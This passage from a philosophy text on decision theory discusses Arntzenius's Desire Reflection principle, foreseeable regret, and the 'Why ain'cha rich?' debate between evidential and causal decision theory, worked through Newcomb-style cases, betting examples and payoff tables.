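Unlike the agent who paid not to look into the box, Mary has already chosen, so her new preference can't lead her to do anything, and she loses nothing by seeing the contents. If anything is wrong with her, it must be that her preference changes foreseeably.

### Desire Reflection

Arntzenius thinks there is something wrong with it. He takes his title from Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien" and proposes that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. *Desire Reflection* is his exact version of this idea:

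value of A now = the average value that she now expects A to have for her later

The principle allows for changes in taste. Someone who likes bananas today may know that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. But if she knows that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for lunch, she shouldn't now want a banana for that lunch.

Arntzenius's argument needs only *Weak Desire Reflection*, which says that conditionalizing on new evidence should never by itself produce a violation of Desire Reflection. For Mary, conditionalizing does produce one. If she is evenly undecided before choosing, she expects the later value of one-boxing to average 5 and that of two-boxing to average 6, but she currently values them at 9 and 2. This mismatch has the same source as in the case of the agent who paid not to look. If Mary followed causal decision theory with the same credences, she would value the acts at 5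 and 6 now and expect those same values on average later.

To defend the principle, Arntzenius first considers a person who would pay 10 cents today to change a future order from orange juice to coffee, and 10 cents tomorrow to change it back. She could lose 20 cents and end up with her original order. He admits that she could avoid the loss by foreseeing the second change and declining the first. Mary can lose money this way only if someone lets her revise her choice after seeing the boxes.

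### The better-informed friend

Arntzenius's other argument is more persuasive. In it, a friend starts with the same credences and utilities as you and then learns something more. He can't tell you what he has learned, but he can tell you what to do. Arntzenius thinks you should surely follow the friend's advice. Your future self is like this friend if she differs from you only in having learned more. So you should also trust her assessment of your options, as Weak Desire Reflection requires.

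This sounds right because it usually is. If a friend has spoken to the vet and tells you to bet on the horse, you should probably bet, because your friend would have given different advice if the vet's findings had been bad, and those findings aren't correlated with whether you bet. But the earlier friend who has looked into the opaque box will say "both" whatever he saw, and what he saw is correlated with your choice.

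An evidential Mary can still respect her friend's judgement. If she takes one box, there is a 90% chance that he has seen $10 and values that act at 10. If she takes both, there is a 90% chance that he has seen an empty box and values that act at 1. Averaging his values for each act, *given that she performs it*, again gives 9 and 2. She accepts his value for each act in each case and rejects only the assumption that his possible observations should have the same weights whichever act she is considering.

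That assumption separates CDT from EDT, so the friend can't settle the dispute between them. Someone who still feels she ought to follow his advice in Newcomb's problem has a reason to take both boxes. But that intuition is plausible because of ordinary cases, where the weights are the same, and it may not show much about a case where they differ.

The same goes for Mary's later view. She typed "one box" because that choice was a sign that the box contained $10. Once she sees the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, and only the extra dollar matters. Her later ranking is correct given what she then knows. It shows that her earlier choice was wrong only if the correlation between her choice and the contents should never have counted as a reason to take one box.

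### A lottery ticket

In his blog post *Desire Reflection* (2008), Schwarz argues that Arntzenius's principle is false even in cases without a predictor. Suppose Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1. If she buys it, she has a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't, an administrative error still gives her a 0.01% chance. Buying is worth $499 and not buying is worth 10 cents, so she should clearly buy.

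Later she forgets whether she bought the ticket, and then learns whether she won. Either way, she will hope that she didn't buy it, since she would then have a dollar more ($1,000 instead of $999 if she won). She could foresee this when she bought the ticket, yet Schwarz finds no mistake in her attitudes or her decision. He concludes that an act can be perfectly fine even when the agent is certain she will later hope she didn't do it.

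Schwarz accepts a different principle, modelled on Bas van Fraassen's rule for beliefs. *On the supposition* that Mary will later value an act at some amount, she should value it at that amount now. She satisfies this rule in both problems. For example, if she learned that she had bought no ticket and would later value not buying at $1,000, she would learn that she had won without paying, which she already values at $1,000.

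A causal theorist can reply that hoping one didn't do something is different from regretting it. If Mary learns that she won, she should be almost certain that she bought the ticket and wouldn't have won without it. Suppose she had been 50% confident that she bought it. After she learns that she won, the causal value of buying is $999 and that of not buying is about 40 cents. After she learns that she lost, the values are about $332 and $0, since there is a one-in-three chance that the ticket would have won but she didn't buy it. Her later causal values average $499 for buying and 10 cents for not buying, the same as before, so she has no regret in the causal sense. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, she would have had a dollar more if she had taken both boxes.

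This reply preserves Desire Reflection as a principle about causal value, but it also weakens the argument against EDT. News values violate the principle in the lottery too, where EDT and CDT both recommend buying the ticket. So a foreseeable change in news value doesn't show that the agent chose wrongly. Arntzenius must also claim that causal value is the kind that matters, which an evidential theorist will deny.

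### Choosing what one will regret

Foreseeable regret is a poor test of a choice even by the standards of causal decision theory, because a rational person can sometimes foresee regretting what she chooses. Suppose ten miners are in one of two shafts, and their rescuer thinks each shaft equally likely. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all ten, blocking the other saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. Blocking neither is clearly best, since blocking either shaft would save only five on average, but she is certain to wish later that she had blocked the shaft the miners were in. Desire Reflection permits her choice, because the value of each option now matches its expected later value.

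CDT also leads to foreseeable regret. Arntzenius discusses Egan's button that kills all psychopaths, using the figures given earlier for Paul. Under CDT, pressing is worth −89 once Paul has decided to press. If he decides not to press, he becomes certain that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing is worth 10. Either way, he regrets his decision as soon as he makes it. If Paul follows EDT instead, he decides not to press and doesn't regret it, provided that all he learns from his decision is what he will do. This is because he had already evaluated each act on the assumption that he would do it.

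Arntzenius concludes that CDT needs changing. In his *deliberational decision theory*, Paul keeps adjusting his credences about what he will do until he has no reason to adjust them further. He stops when he is about 10% confident that he will press, because pressing and not pressing then have the same causal value. The theory assesses the credences Paul ends up with and doesn't prescribe an act, which Arntzenius admits is odd.

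Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, defends CDT by arguing that an agent in Egan's cases can rationally choose an act that she knows she will later regret. On his view, rationality requires only that she maximise causal expected utility, using credences that accurately reflect all her available evidence about what her acts are likely to cause. There may even be cases where she is sure to regret whatever she does.

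A causal theorist who agrees with Joyce can't condemn Mary's choice just because she will regret it. He might point out that she had an alternative she wouldn't regret, while Paul had none. But the rescuer also had an alternative with less risk of regret, since blocking one of the shafts would have given her an even chance of having none. Mary's case is different because *the same* alternative will look better whatever she sees, and her choice doesn't affect what she sees. This is the causal version of dominance, which one-boxers already reject, so her regret adds no independent argument for two-boxing.

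### Which later judgements are good guides?

Suppose the agent's act neither affects what she later learns nor is evidence about it. Each possible piece of news, E, is then equally likely whichever act A she considers:

V(A) = the sum, over all E, of P(E) × V(A given E)

Under this condition, EDT and CDT both make the value of an act match its expected later value. The severity of an illness is one example. The doctor who couldn't tell how ill her patient was estimated his chance of dying at 22.5% with the drug and 35% without it. If a later test shows that his illness was mild, the figures become 5% and 10%. These figures give a better estimate of what the drug was worth to him, and they will help her with the next patient with a mild illness. They don't show whether she reasoned well, because she didn't have the test result when she made her choice.

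Whether the patient survived is a much worse guide. Suppose the drug also causes nausea. Whether he lived or died, it would have been better without the nausea. A reviewer who compared the options this way would reject every effective drug with side effects. She can't hold survival fixed when she compares giving the drug with withholding it, because survival depends partly on the treatment. She could still learn something about how well the drug works from the deaths of many patients.

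The contents of the opaque box are like the severity of the illness in that the agent's choice doesn't affect them, so causal theorists hold them fixed when they compare the two acts. But the contents are also like the patient's survival, because her choice is evidence about them, so evidential theorists don't hold them fixed.

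## Do the higher average winnings of one-boxers show that they choose rightly?

A single bad result is weak evidence against a choice, but a long run of them is usually stronger evidence. In Newcomb's problem with a 90% reliable predictor, people who take one box average $900,000 and people who take both average $101,000. One-boxers often ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis, a two-boxer, used the question as the title of a 1981 paper, and it is now the name of the best-known argument for EDT.

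Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, set the argument out in four steps, which Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes in nearly this form:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing brings a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better.
4. CDT therefore commits anyone who faces the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

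Some defenders of one-boxing argue that it is rational because its average return is higher. Wells points out that this begs the question if "average return" is only another name for expected value as EDT calculates it. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers end up richer, and the proposed explanation is that they choose rationally while two-boxers don't.

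### Blue eyes

Causal theorists explain the higher winnings differently, and Wells credits their explanation to a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper. He illustrates it with Bluecomb, the problem in which an observer fills the opaque box for people who look blue-eyed. Two people face it every month. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box and nearly always leaves with $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and nearly always leaves with $1,000. Blue is far richer because of his eyes, even though his choices cost him $1,000 a month, and Green could not have done better than he did.

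Wells explains the winnings in Newcomb's problem in the same way. If the predictor relies on a brain scan, one-boxers are rich because they tend to have the property that the scan detects. Schwarz gives a more familiar example in his blog post *Why ain'cha rich?*. People who fly first class are richer than people who fly economy, but nobody should buy a first-class ticket to become rich.

Evidential theorists can accept all of this about Bluecomb. An agent who follows EDT and knows her own eye colour takes both boxes, because she compares only people with her eye colour, and among them two-boxers average $1,000 more. In Newcomb's problem, she doesn't know what the scan found, so she can't narrow the comparison in the same way. According to Schwarz, Ahmed holds in general that what counts as foreseeable depends on the agent's evidence when she chooses. On this view, Bluecomb shows only that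 averages mislead someone who ignores what she already knows.

This is a good answer, but it commits the evidential theorist to saying that an agent who has never seen her own eyes should one-box in Bluecomb. Suppose half of all people have blue eyes, and 60% of blue-eyed people one-box compared with 40% of everyone else. If the agent has no reason to think herself an exception, one-boxing should make her 60% confident that her eyes are blue, and two-boxing only 40%. Under EDT, she should therefore leave the $1,000 behind. Causal theorists will find this as mistaken as one-boxing in the original problem, so the analogy is unlikely to persuade either side.

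Ahmed has also challenged the idea of opportunity that the causal reply relies on, using thought experiments about free will called Frankfurt cases. In a typical one, someone acts in a certain way on her own, but a neuroscientist would have forced her to act that way if she had been about to do anything else. Many philosophers say she had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that some of these cases are also Newcomb problems, so anyone who defends two-boxing by appealing to opportunities has to say that certain opportunities do exist in Frankfurt cases.

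### A losing run at baseball

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius answers the taunt with a case in which, he claims, evidential agents predictably end up poorer. Mary bets on every game in a long series between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of the games, and each time she must choose one of two bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

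A bet on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70, and a bet on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70. If she has no further information, she should bet on the Yankees according to both EDT and CDT.

Now a perfect predictor of both her choices and the games tells her before each bet whether she will win it. If she is going to win, a bet on the Yankees will gain her $1 and a bet on the Red Sox $2. If she is going to lose, a bet on the Yankees will lose her $2 and a bet on the Red Sox $1. EDT therefore recommends the Red Sox whichever announcement she hears. But the Yankees still win 90% of the games, so following EDT loses her an average of 70 cents a game. An agent who follows causal decision theory and stays 90% confident in the Yankees keeps betting on them and gains an average of 70 cents a game.

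It may seem impossible for the better bet after each announcement to be the worse bet overall. The totals for 1,000 games show how it happens:

| | Told she will win | Told she will lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always backs the Yankees | 900 games, +$900 | 100 games, −$200 | +$700 |
| Always backs the Red Sox | 100 games, +$200 | 900 games, −$900 | −$700 |

After either announcement, a Red Sox backer does $1 a game better than a Yankees backer, but she hears the bad announcement nine times as often. This is another instance of Simpson's paradox.

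Ahmed and Price object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Wells agrees that the example fails, and says it mixes two points of view. Before the announcement, Mary expects the Yankees to be the better bet, and EDT recommends betting on them. After it, she expects the Red Sox to be the better bet, and EDT recommends them instead. The Red Sox are the better bet among people who have heard the same announcement. Evidential agents seem to do worse only if we combine the choices they make after the announcement with the averages from before it.

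Ahmed and Price also object that the case is subtly incoherent, drawing on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe that she affects the past. To see how a problem could arise, suppose Mary plans to back the Red Sox if the predictor says she will win, and the Yankees if the predictor says she will lose. If the Yankees are going to win, either prediction would be false. So nobody who is free to adopt this plan can be sure that the predictor is perfect.

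The causal agent's success is also less secure than it looks, because Arntzenius assumes, as he notes, that she has no credences about which bet she will make. Wells shows that if she does have such credences, then when she hears that she will lose, her confidence in a Yankees win must equal her confidence that she will bet on the Red Sox. CDT recommends betting on the Yankees only if that confidence is above two-thirds, so she can have good reason to bet on them only while she expects not to. Under either theory, Mary would pay a small fee to silence the predictor for the whole series, provided that she could foresee her own choices. She would then bet on the Yankees every time, and evidential and causal agents would do equally well.

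### A fair coin and a light

Wells then offers his own case, meant to avoid these problems. It builds on a simple game in which a fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and the player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Players who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, while those who pay lose $2,000. This gap in winnings does show who chooses well, because everyone has the same chance of getting the cheque.

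*Newcomb Coin Toss* adds a predictor and a light. After the coin has settled what is in the box, the predictor forecasts whether the player will buy it and sets the light by these rules:

- If the box contains the cheque and the forecast is "take it for free", the light goes on.
- If the box contains the bill and the forecast is "buy", the light stays off.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tosses another fair coin to decide.

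The player may look at the light before choosing. If she would rather choose without looking, she must pay $2,000. Suppose the predictor is perfect, and that 400 players buy the box and 400 take it for free:

| Light | Choice | Cheque | Bill | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Buy | 100 | 0 | +$3,000 |
| On | Take for free | 200 | 100 | +$2,667 |
| Off | Buy | 100 | 200 | −$3,667 |
| Off | Take for free | 0 | 100 | −$4,000 |

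An evidential agent who looks at the light will buy the box whatever it shows, since buying has the higher average in either case. But overall, half of the buyers and half of those who take the box for free have the cheque, so before looking she values buying at −$2,000 and taking the box for free at $1,000. If she can foresee that she will buy after looking, she pays the $2,000 to avoid looking, and would pay up to $3,000. She then takes the box for free, which leaves her with an average loss of $1,000. A causal agent takes the box for free whatever the light shows, because buying it never changes what is inside. She has no reason to pay to avoid looking, so she gains an average of $1,000.

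Wells shows that EDT gives the same advice even if the predictor is only 99% reliable. With these payoffs, the reliability has to be above about 96.8%. Below that, the evidential agent would take the box for free even after looking, and she would have no reason to pay.

An evidential agent would also pay not to see inside the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, but she would still end up richer than causal agents, because the predictor favours people who go on to take one box. In Newcomb Coin Toss, everyone is equally likely to get the cheque, so Wells concludes that evidential agents do worse there because EDT gives them bad advice.

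A defender could blame the evidential agent's worse results on her inability to bind herself, as Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne did in Eve's case. Wells replies that causal agents in this game can't bind themselves either, so this inability can't explain why evidential agents do worse.

### Do the two agents face the same problem?

Ahmed replied to Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*. He argues that Wells has not described a decision problem in which evidential agents do worse, because Wells's example can generate four different problems, and evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in each of them. He adds that in another case, causal agents have the same opportunities as evidential agents and end up poorer.

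The table shows how the first part of this reply can work. Among players who see that the light is on, evidential agents average $3,000 and causal agents $2,667. Among players who see that it is off, evidential agents lose less. Ahmed argues, as Weatherson reports, that the two kinds of agent also have different evidence before they look about what will happen later, because each expects to keep following her own theory. Given that an evidential agent will buy the box if she looks, paying the $2,000 improves her average result from −$2,000 to −$1,000. Isaacs and Levinstein reject EDT but agree with Ahmed that Wells is comparing agents in different decision problems.

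Weatherson thinks this reply would also defeat the argument for one-boxing. In Newcomb's problem, the one-boxer thinks there is probably a million dollars in front of her, and the two-boxer thinks the opaque box is probably empty. If a difference in beliefs makes a comparison unfair, then it is also unfair to compare the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers.

Ahmed could answer that the two cases differ in the credences EDT relies on, which are conditional on each act. In Newcomb's problem, both agents can share these credences. Each can be 90% confident that the opaque box is full given that she takes only that box, and 10% confident given that she takes both. In Newcomb Coin Toss, their conditional credences differ, because the evidential agent expects to buy the box if she looks and the causal agent doesn't. This difference is real, but it exists only because one of them follows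 EDT. Ahmed can therefore defend each of the evidential agent's acts, given what she expects of herself. This is a weaker response to the complaint that following EDT throughout leaves her $2,000 worse off, on average, than someone with the same chance of a cheque.

### Money received and money earned

If one-boxers have better opportunities, a fairer comparison would be between people with equal opportunities, but it is difficult to make. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* uses a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer to explore how to make it.

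Suppose half of 1,000 one-boxers and half of 1,000 two-boxers find the opaque box full. The two-boxers average $1,000 more, but the predictor was right about only 500 people in each group, which is no better than guessing. If 90% of each group find the box full, the predictor was right about 900 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers, which is still only half of the 2,000 people. Whenever groups of equal size have the same share of full boxes, the predictor is right about only half the people overall. The one-boxer in the dialogue objects that people who know they are predictable have no reason to care how they would do if they weren't.

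Gallow's two-boxer could instead ask whether a different choice would have won more from the boxes a player actually faced. Two-boxers pass this test and one-boxers fail it, but in some games everyone fails. Suppose an 80% reliable predictor puts $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects the player not to open. Players who open the black door win $20 on average, but would have averaged $80 by opening the white door in the same games. The same is true with the colours reversed.

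She settles on comparing how much each choice adds or loses. Two-boxing adds $1,000 to what the player would otherwise have had, and one-boxing loses $1,000. Opening either door loses $60 on average, so both are permissible. On this view, the million doesn't show that the one-boxer chose wisely, just as a large inheritance doesn't show that an heir invests wisely.

Players who follow this rule can end up with less money than a safe alternative would have given them. In another of Gallow's games, one envelope contains $20. The other contains $100 if a 90% reliable predictor expected the player to take the $20, and nothing otherwise. People who take the uncertain envelope average $10, which is $10 less than they could have had. People who take the $20 get twice as much, but in their games the other envelope would have averaged $90, so they give up $70. The rule therefore recommends the uncertain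 envelope. Gallow's two-boxer accepts this result and concludes that rational people may be poor. Her opponent thinks this is silly, and even readers who take both of Newcomb's boxes may hesitate to agree with her.

### Coins and signals

Weatherson uses Gallow's theory to construct a game in which evidential agents do worse and Ahmed's complaint about different beliefs doesn't apply. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows the result to the player but not to the predictor. The player announces "up" or "down", and the predictor then guesses how the coin landed. The predictor has already forecast, almost infallibly, what the player would announce after heads and after tails. The player's payoffs are:

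| Coin | Announcement | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone should say "up", and the predictor knows this. After tails, the right announcement depends on the theory, and EDT recommends "down". If a player would also say "up" after tails, her announcement doesn't reveal how the coin landed, so the predictor guesses at random and she gets 34 on average. A player who says "down" after tails gets 44, because the predictor works out that the coin landed tails.

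Gallow's theory compares each announcement with its alternative. If the predictor expects "up" after tails, then "up" is worth 34 and a surprising "down" would be worth 22, so "up" adds 12. If the predictor expects "down", then "down" is worth 44 and a surprising "up" would be worth 40, so "down" adds only 4. The theory therefore recommends "up". (Other causal theories give different advice here, although they all recommend two-boxing.)

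An evidential agent gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. An agent who follows Gallow's theory says "up" every time, so the predictor can't tell from her answer how the coin landed. Her four equally likely payoffs are 40, 400, 40 and 28, which average 127.

When the coin lands tails, both agents believe that they would have said "up" after heads and that the predictor knew it, so different beliefs about their other choices can't explain their different results. An evidential theorist can still reply that players who see tails do better by saying "down", since they get 44 instead of 34. Gallow's follower is richer overall only because of the games where the coin lands heads. In those games both agents say "up", but she averages 220 and the evidential agent gets 40, because the predictor knows what each would have said after tails.

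If the payoff of 400 were below 60, evidential agents would have the higher average, but neither theory's advice would change as long as the payoff stayed above zero. Which theory makes people richer in this game therefore depends on a number that is irrelevant, on both theories, at the one point where they disagree. Weatherson doesn't present this as a refutation of EDT, but he concludes that evidential theorists can't consistently use average winnings to support their theory. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, also denies that one-boxers' winnings vindicate EDT, arguing that its success doesn't generalise to other problems.

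### What must a fair comparison hold fixed?

Average winnings help us judge between two choices only if the people who made them faced the same decision. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which the host offers a five-star menu to guests who have endorsed CDT, and a choice between rotten meat and stale bread to those who have endorsed EDT. The CDT guests eat better, but everyone agrees that this is no evidence for CDT. The dispute is about which differences between people matter, and Schwarz distinguishes three views.

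Ahmed counts two people as facing the same decision if they have the same information. By this standard, one-boxers do better than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, and Red Sox backers do better than Yankees backers once they have heard the announcement.

Schwarz also holds fixed the relevant facts that the agent can't control, even if she doesn't know them. Someone choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 then faces a different decision from someone choosing between nothing and $1,000. In each decision, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers.

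Defenders of functional decision theory seem to group people more broadly, by the general type of problem they face. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, they count people who see a full box together with people who see an empty one. On this count, people who would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing a full box are far richer than people who would always take both boxes, and evidential agents are in the poorer group. Evidential theorists can reply that people who see different things face different decisions, but causal theorists say much the same about people whose opaque boxes have different contents.

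Schwarz thinks that nobody can justify any of these groupings without assuming the theory it supports, so "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question. This seems right, because EDT's formula calculates the average return from an act among people who share the agent's evidence and are otherwise typical. Saying that this average should decide the matter just restates EDT. Holding the contents of the box fixed likewise restates CDT's version of dominance.

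The choice of what to count matters even without a predictor. Isaacs and Levinstein turn the argument from average winnings against EDT in the case of John, the prisoner who pays to rig a warning light. Prisoners who pay are poorer and face torture just as often, so those who don't pay do better on average. The payers look better off only if we count red lights instead of prisoners. Most people will feel that we should count prisoners. An evidential theorist who agrees has to explain why John should ignore the statistic about red lights when he is looking at one.

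Both sides can still agree that, given the winnings, someone who hasn't yet met the predictor should become a one-boxer if she can still influence the forecast by deciding what kind of agent to be. Schwarz accepts this, but denies that this determines what she should do once the forecast has been made.
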